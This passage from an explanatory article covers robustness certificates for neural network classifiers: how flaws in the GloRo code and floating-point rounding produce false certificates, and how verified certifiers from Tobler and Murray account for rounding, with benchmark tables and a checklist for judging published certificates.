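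To show how an attacker could exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The network still computed the same function, but the GloRo code now returned a tiny Lipschitz bound and reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy at that radius is at most about 13%. Brau and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the share of adversarial examples was greater than 98.42%.

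The code also mishandles ties. When it looks for the winning class's closest rival, it skips every class with the highest score instead of only the winner. If all scores are equal, no rival is left, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius even though the input lies exactly on a boundary between classes. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

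The remaining flaw comes from floating-point arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues built a network with one input x and two scores, wx and −wx, where w is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive number that float32 stores at full precision. The gap between the scores has a Lipschitz constant of 2w, but the GloRo code returned 0 and so certified every prediction at every radius. The cause is probably underflow, since computing a norm involves squaring the weights, and w² is so far below the smallest positive float32 number that it becomes 0.

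### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that a program meets its specification. The program computes upper bounds on the layer norms by Gram iteration, combines them into a Lipschitz bound for each pair of classes, and applies the usual pairwise margin test. Dafny's verifier confirms that whenever the program certifies a radius ε, every input within ε of the original gets the same class.

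The program calculates with exact fractions, so nothing overflows or underflows. To keep the fractions short, it cuts off each Gram iterate after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It also rounds square roots up. For the network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, it returns a Lipschitz bound of 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is sound but far too high.

The proof takes some standard facts as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the rule that a matrix's spectral norm is at most its Frobenius norm. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The specification also describes a network that computes with real numbers, which no deployed network does.

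For networks trained in good faith, the verified program issues almost as many certificates as the GloRo code. It certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo, and on CIFAR-10 the difference was 0.30 percentage points. But exact fractions are slow to compute with, and computing the norms took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. After that, certifying each prediction took about 8 milliseconds.

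### False certificates from rounding in the network

A Lipschitz bound usually exceeds the network's true sensitivity, but Murray tested the Dafny program and found that this looseness is not enough to absorb the rounding errors in the network's scores. The search for counterexamples starts with an attack that pushes a test image across a class boundary, then moves back along the line towards the original image. It looks for a point that the program certifies even though the float32 network assigns a different class to another point within the certified radius.

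This search produced 30 false certificates for each of three networks, and Murray confirmed all of them in exact arithmetic. Their radii were about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009 with float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, and fell to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ or less with float64, which keeps 53.

Murray also looked for false certificates that would matter in practice, at the standard radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. Both images had to have ordinary 8-bit pixel values. Murray found none, though the search was not exhaustive. The result is plausible because the rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the check by a wide margin.

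An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes very little, and biases have no effect on the Lipschitz bound. In float32, the large intermediate values make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3.

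For 24 of those images, Murray found another ordinary image within the radius, and the float32 network classified it differently. The count was 204 (2.5% of the certified images) on Fashion MNIST with biases of three million, and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10 with biases of four million. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss cases.

Suppose a program computes the ramp function f(x), adds a million, subtracts it again, and uses the result minus 0.51 as the score of a two-class classifier. Near a million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1/16 apart, so the program in effect rounds f(x) to the nearest multiple of 1/16. At x = 0.54 the exact score is 0.03, and the exact Lipschitz constant of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.03. But the program returns 0.5625 − 0.51 = 0.0525 at x = 0.54 and 0.5 − 0.51 = −0.01 at x = 0.53. The class changes within a distance of 0.01, so the certificate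 is false.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. The rounded function is a step function that jumps by 1/16 at x = 0.53125, however close together the points on either side are. The ratio of output change to input change therefore has no upper limit, so the function is not Lipschitz. Two different float32 inputs cannot be arbitrarily close, but even for neighbouring float32 numbers, the ratio at this jump is about a million. A constant that large would shrink every certified radius to less than a millionth.

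### A separate allowance for rounding

Murray's solution is to keep the Lipschitz bound of the exact network and account for rounding separately. Let L be the Lipschitz bound for the gap between the winning class and a rival. Let E₀ bound the rounding error in this gap at the original input, and let E bound it at every input in the ball of radius ε. The certificate requires

observed gap − Lε − E₀ − E > 0

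for every rival. The exact gap at the original input may be smaller than the observed one by E₀. Moving to another input in the ball can lower the exact gap by Lε, and rounding at that input can lower the computed gap by a further E. TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* describes the same principle for proofs in Lean: if an exact output stays above a threshold by some margin, the float32 output stays above it too, provided that the rounding error is smaller than the margin.

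In the ramp example, rounding to a multiple of 1/16 changes the score by at most 1/32, so E₀ + E = 0.0625. At x = 0.54 the observed score is 0.0525, which is less than 0.0625, so no radius can be certified. At x = 0.7 the observed score is 0.1775, and the certified radius is 0.115. This certificate is valid because the program's output changes class only at a distance of about 0.169.

For a whole network, the allowance comes from two numbers per layer. One is rᵢ, an upper bound on the length of the list of hidden values for any input in the ball. The other is Dᵢ, an upper bound on the distance between the exact list and the rounded one. They start at r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε and D₀ = 0. For a ReLU network,

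rᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖ rᵢ₋₁ + ‖bᵢ‖

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖ Dᵢ₋₁ + κᵢ ‖|Wᵢ|‖ (rᵢ₋₁ + Dᵢ₋₁) + u‖bᵢ‖,

apart from a minute term for underflow. Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in float32, and κᵢ is roughly u times one more than the layer's number of inputs. The matrix |Wᵢ| contains the absolute values of the weights.

The term ‖Wᵢ‖ Dᵢ₋₁ accounts for errors from earlier layers, which this layer can amplify like any other change. The other terms account for new errors, and they depend on |Wᵢ| because large positive and negative products may cancel while their rounding errors remain. This happens in the networks with altered biases. For the MNIST network, r is at least 11 million after the last hidden layer, and κ is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the output layer. Their product is 87, so the allowance is at least 87 times the combined size of the two classes' output weights. Murray's certifier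 issues no certificates for the altered networks at the standard radii.

The error formulas fail if a number becomes too large for its format, which happens above about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in float32 and above 65,504 in float16. Before computing Dᵢ, the certifier checks that no product or sum in layer i can exceed this limit for any input in the ball. The check has to use the rounded hidden vector, which may be longer than the exact one by up to Dᵢ₋₁, so the certifier alternates between the overflow check and the error bound, layer by layer.

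### Faster norms with a tracked error

The Lipschitz bound and the allowance both require upper bounds on spectral norms. Gram iteration mostly multiplies matrices, and Murray does this in float64 instead of exact fractions. If the computed product differs from the exact one by at most ξ in the Frobenius norm, their spectral norms also differ by at most ξ, so adding ξ to the computed product's spectral norm gives a valid upper bound. The program calculates ξ from the size of the matrix and its entries, adds the error from rescaling, and carries the total through the square roots at the end. If an entry overflows, the program issues no certificate.

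With this method, the norms for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, although on a newer laptop. Part of the speedup comes from using the smaller of WᵀW and WWᵀ, which have the same norm. On the three image networks that Tobler and colleagues used, the results agreed with the exact fractions to within 4 parts in 10¹¹.

### What the allowance costs

The table shows certified robust accuracy in percent. The "measured" column is for a version that tightens the allowance before deployment. It runs the same network in float64, where rounding errors are about half a billion times smaller, to measure the float32 errors at the test input and the actual norms of the vectors of hidden values. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains measurements from simulated particle collisions. The last two columns are for GPUPoly, part of a verifier called ERAN.

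| Dataset | Radius | Exact arithmetic | Float32 | Float32, measured | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |
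| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 | not tested | not tested |

The allowance has little effect except on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the term Lε grows with the radius. The input length is about 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 but only 35 times on EMNIST with 62 classes. Network size does not explain the difference, because the networks for these two datasets have the same hidden layers.

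Accounting for rounding invalidated no certificates in float64 but all of them in float16. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, which makes κ at least 1.5 in float16, so the error bound can exceed the hidden values.

Murray knows of no other public verifier besides ERAN that accounts for floating-point execution in networks of this size. GPUPoly bounds each neuron with linear functions and adds a rounding allowance to every product. GPUPoly's float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks, so Murray adapted its float64 mode to allow for float32 rounding. These allowances build up through the layers, which explains the large losses in the last column.

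The comparison favours GPUPoly because the adapted mode undercounts the rounding errors in additions, and because GPUPoly had to certify only the largest maximum-norm ball that fits inside the Euclidean one. But it also favours Murray's certifier, since all the networks were trained with GloRo, which minimises the kind of global Lipschitz bound that this certifier uses.

Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, while the adapted GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. Even with the time for computing the norms included and spread over the test images, the slowest version of Murray's certifier was 11 to 26 times faster.

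### What remains unverified

The proof checker Rocq confirms Murray's main theorems, given ten standard axioms about the spectral norm. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that have not been proved correct. Murray checked that its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the Dafny program's results on three networks, and audited the rest. The certifier also rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. A program that rejects everything would pass that test too, but this one certifies most images on five of the six datasets.

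Murray developed the proofs and the Python code with generative AI. This matters little for the theorems, because Rocq checks every step and a person has to review only the definitions, axioms and final statements. But a mistake in the Python code could still lead to a false certificate.

The theorems also require activation functions that cause no rounding, such as the ReLU, so they do not apply to tanh or the sigmoid. They do not yet cover skip connections, or batch normalisation unless it has been merged into a linear layer. Murray expects the theorems to extend to zero-padded convolutions, given upper bounds on the convolutions' norms.

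The Rocq proof also assumes that the computer stores extremely small numbers with reduced precision, but TensorFlow, which the GloRo code uses, replaces them with zero in float32. Murray therefore ran the networks in NumPy. Slightly larger error terms would cover TensorFlow's behaviour, but the pen-and-paper argument for this has not been checked in Rocq.

### A checklist for published certificates

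Someone who wants to rely on a published certificate can check four things.

- **The direction of each approximation.** Norms and Lipschitz bounds must be too high if they are not exact, and margins too low. Power iteration, sampled gradients and a maximisation that stopped at a local optimum all err the wrong way. The final division matters as well. Murray cites work from 2024 by Jiankai Jin and colleagues, who found adversarial examples inside certified radii that rounding had inflated.
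- **The number format.** A certificate for float32 says nothing about the same network in float16. The order of additions can matter too. According to Murray, Attila Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can build a network whose behaviour changes with the order of summation or the precision. For networks such as LipNeXt, Brau and colleagues add that the Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic used in training, so the norms need a fresh calculation from the final weights.
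- **The exact weights and operations.** The certified weights must be the ones in use, after the last training step and any compression or conversion. Exporting a network to another file format can also change how it pads images or which tokens it masks. *TorchLean* warns that a certificate for the wrong padding is still a certificate, but for a different computation.
- **The trusted software.** A proof of the theory does not cover the program that applies it, and a proof of that program does not cover the graphics card that runs the network. TorchLean's *Verification* separates what Lean has proved, what it has recomputed or checked from another program's output, and what it merely assumes. Execution on a graphics card belongs to the assumptions, as TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics* makes explicit. A certificate that comes with such a list is easier to judge than one described only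 as "verified".
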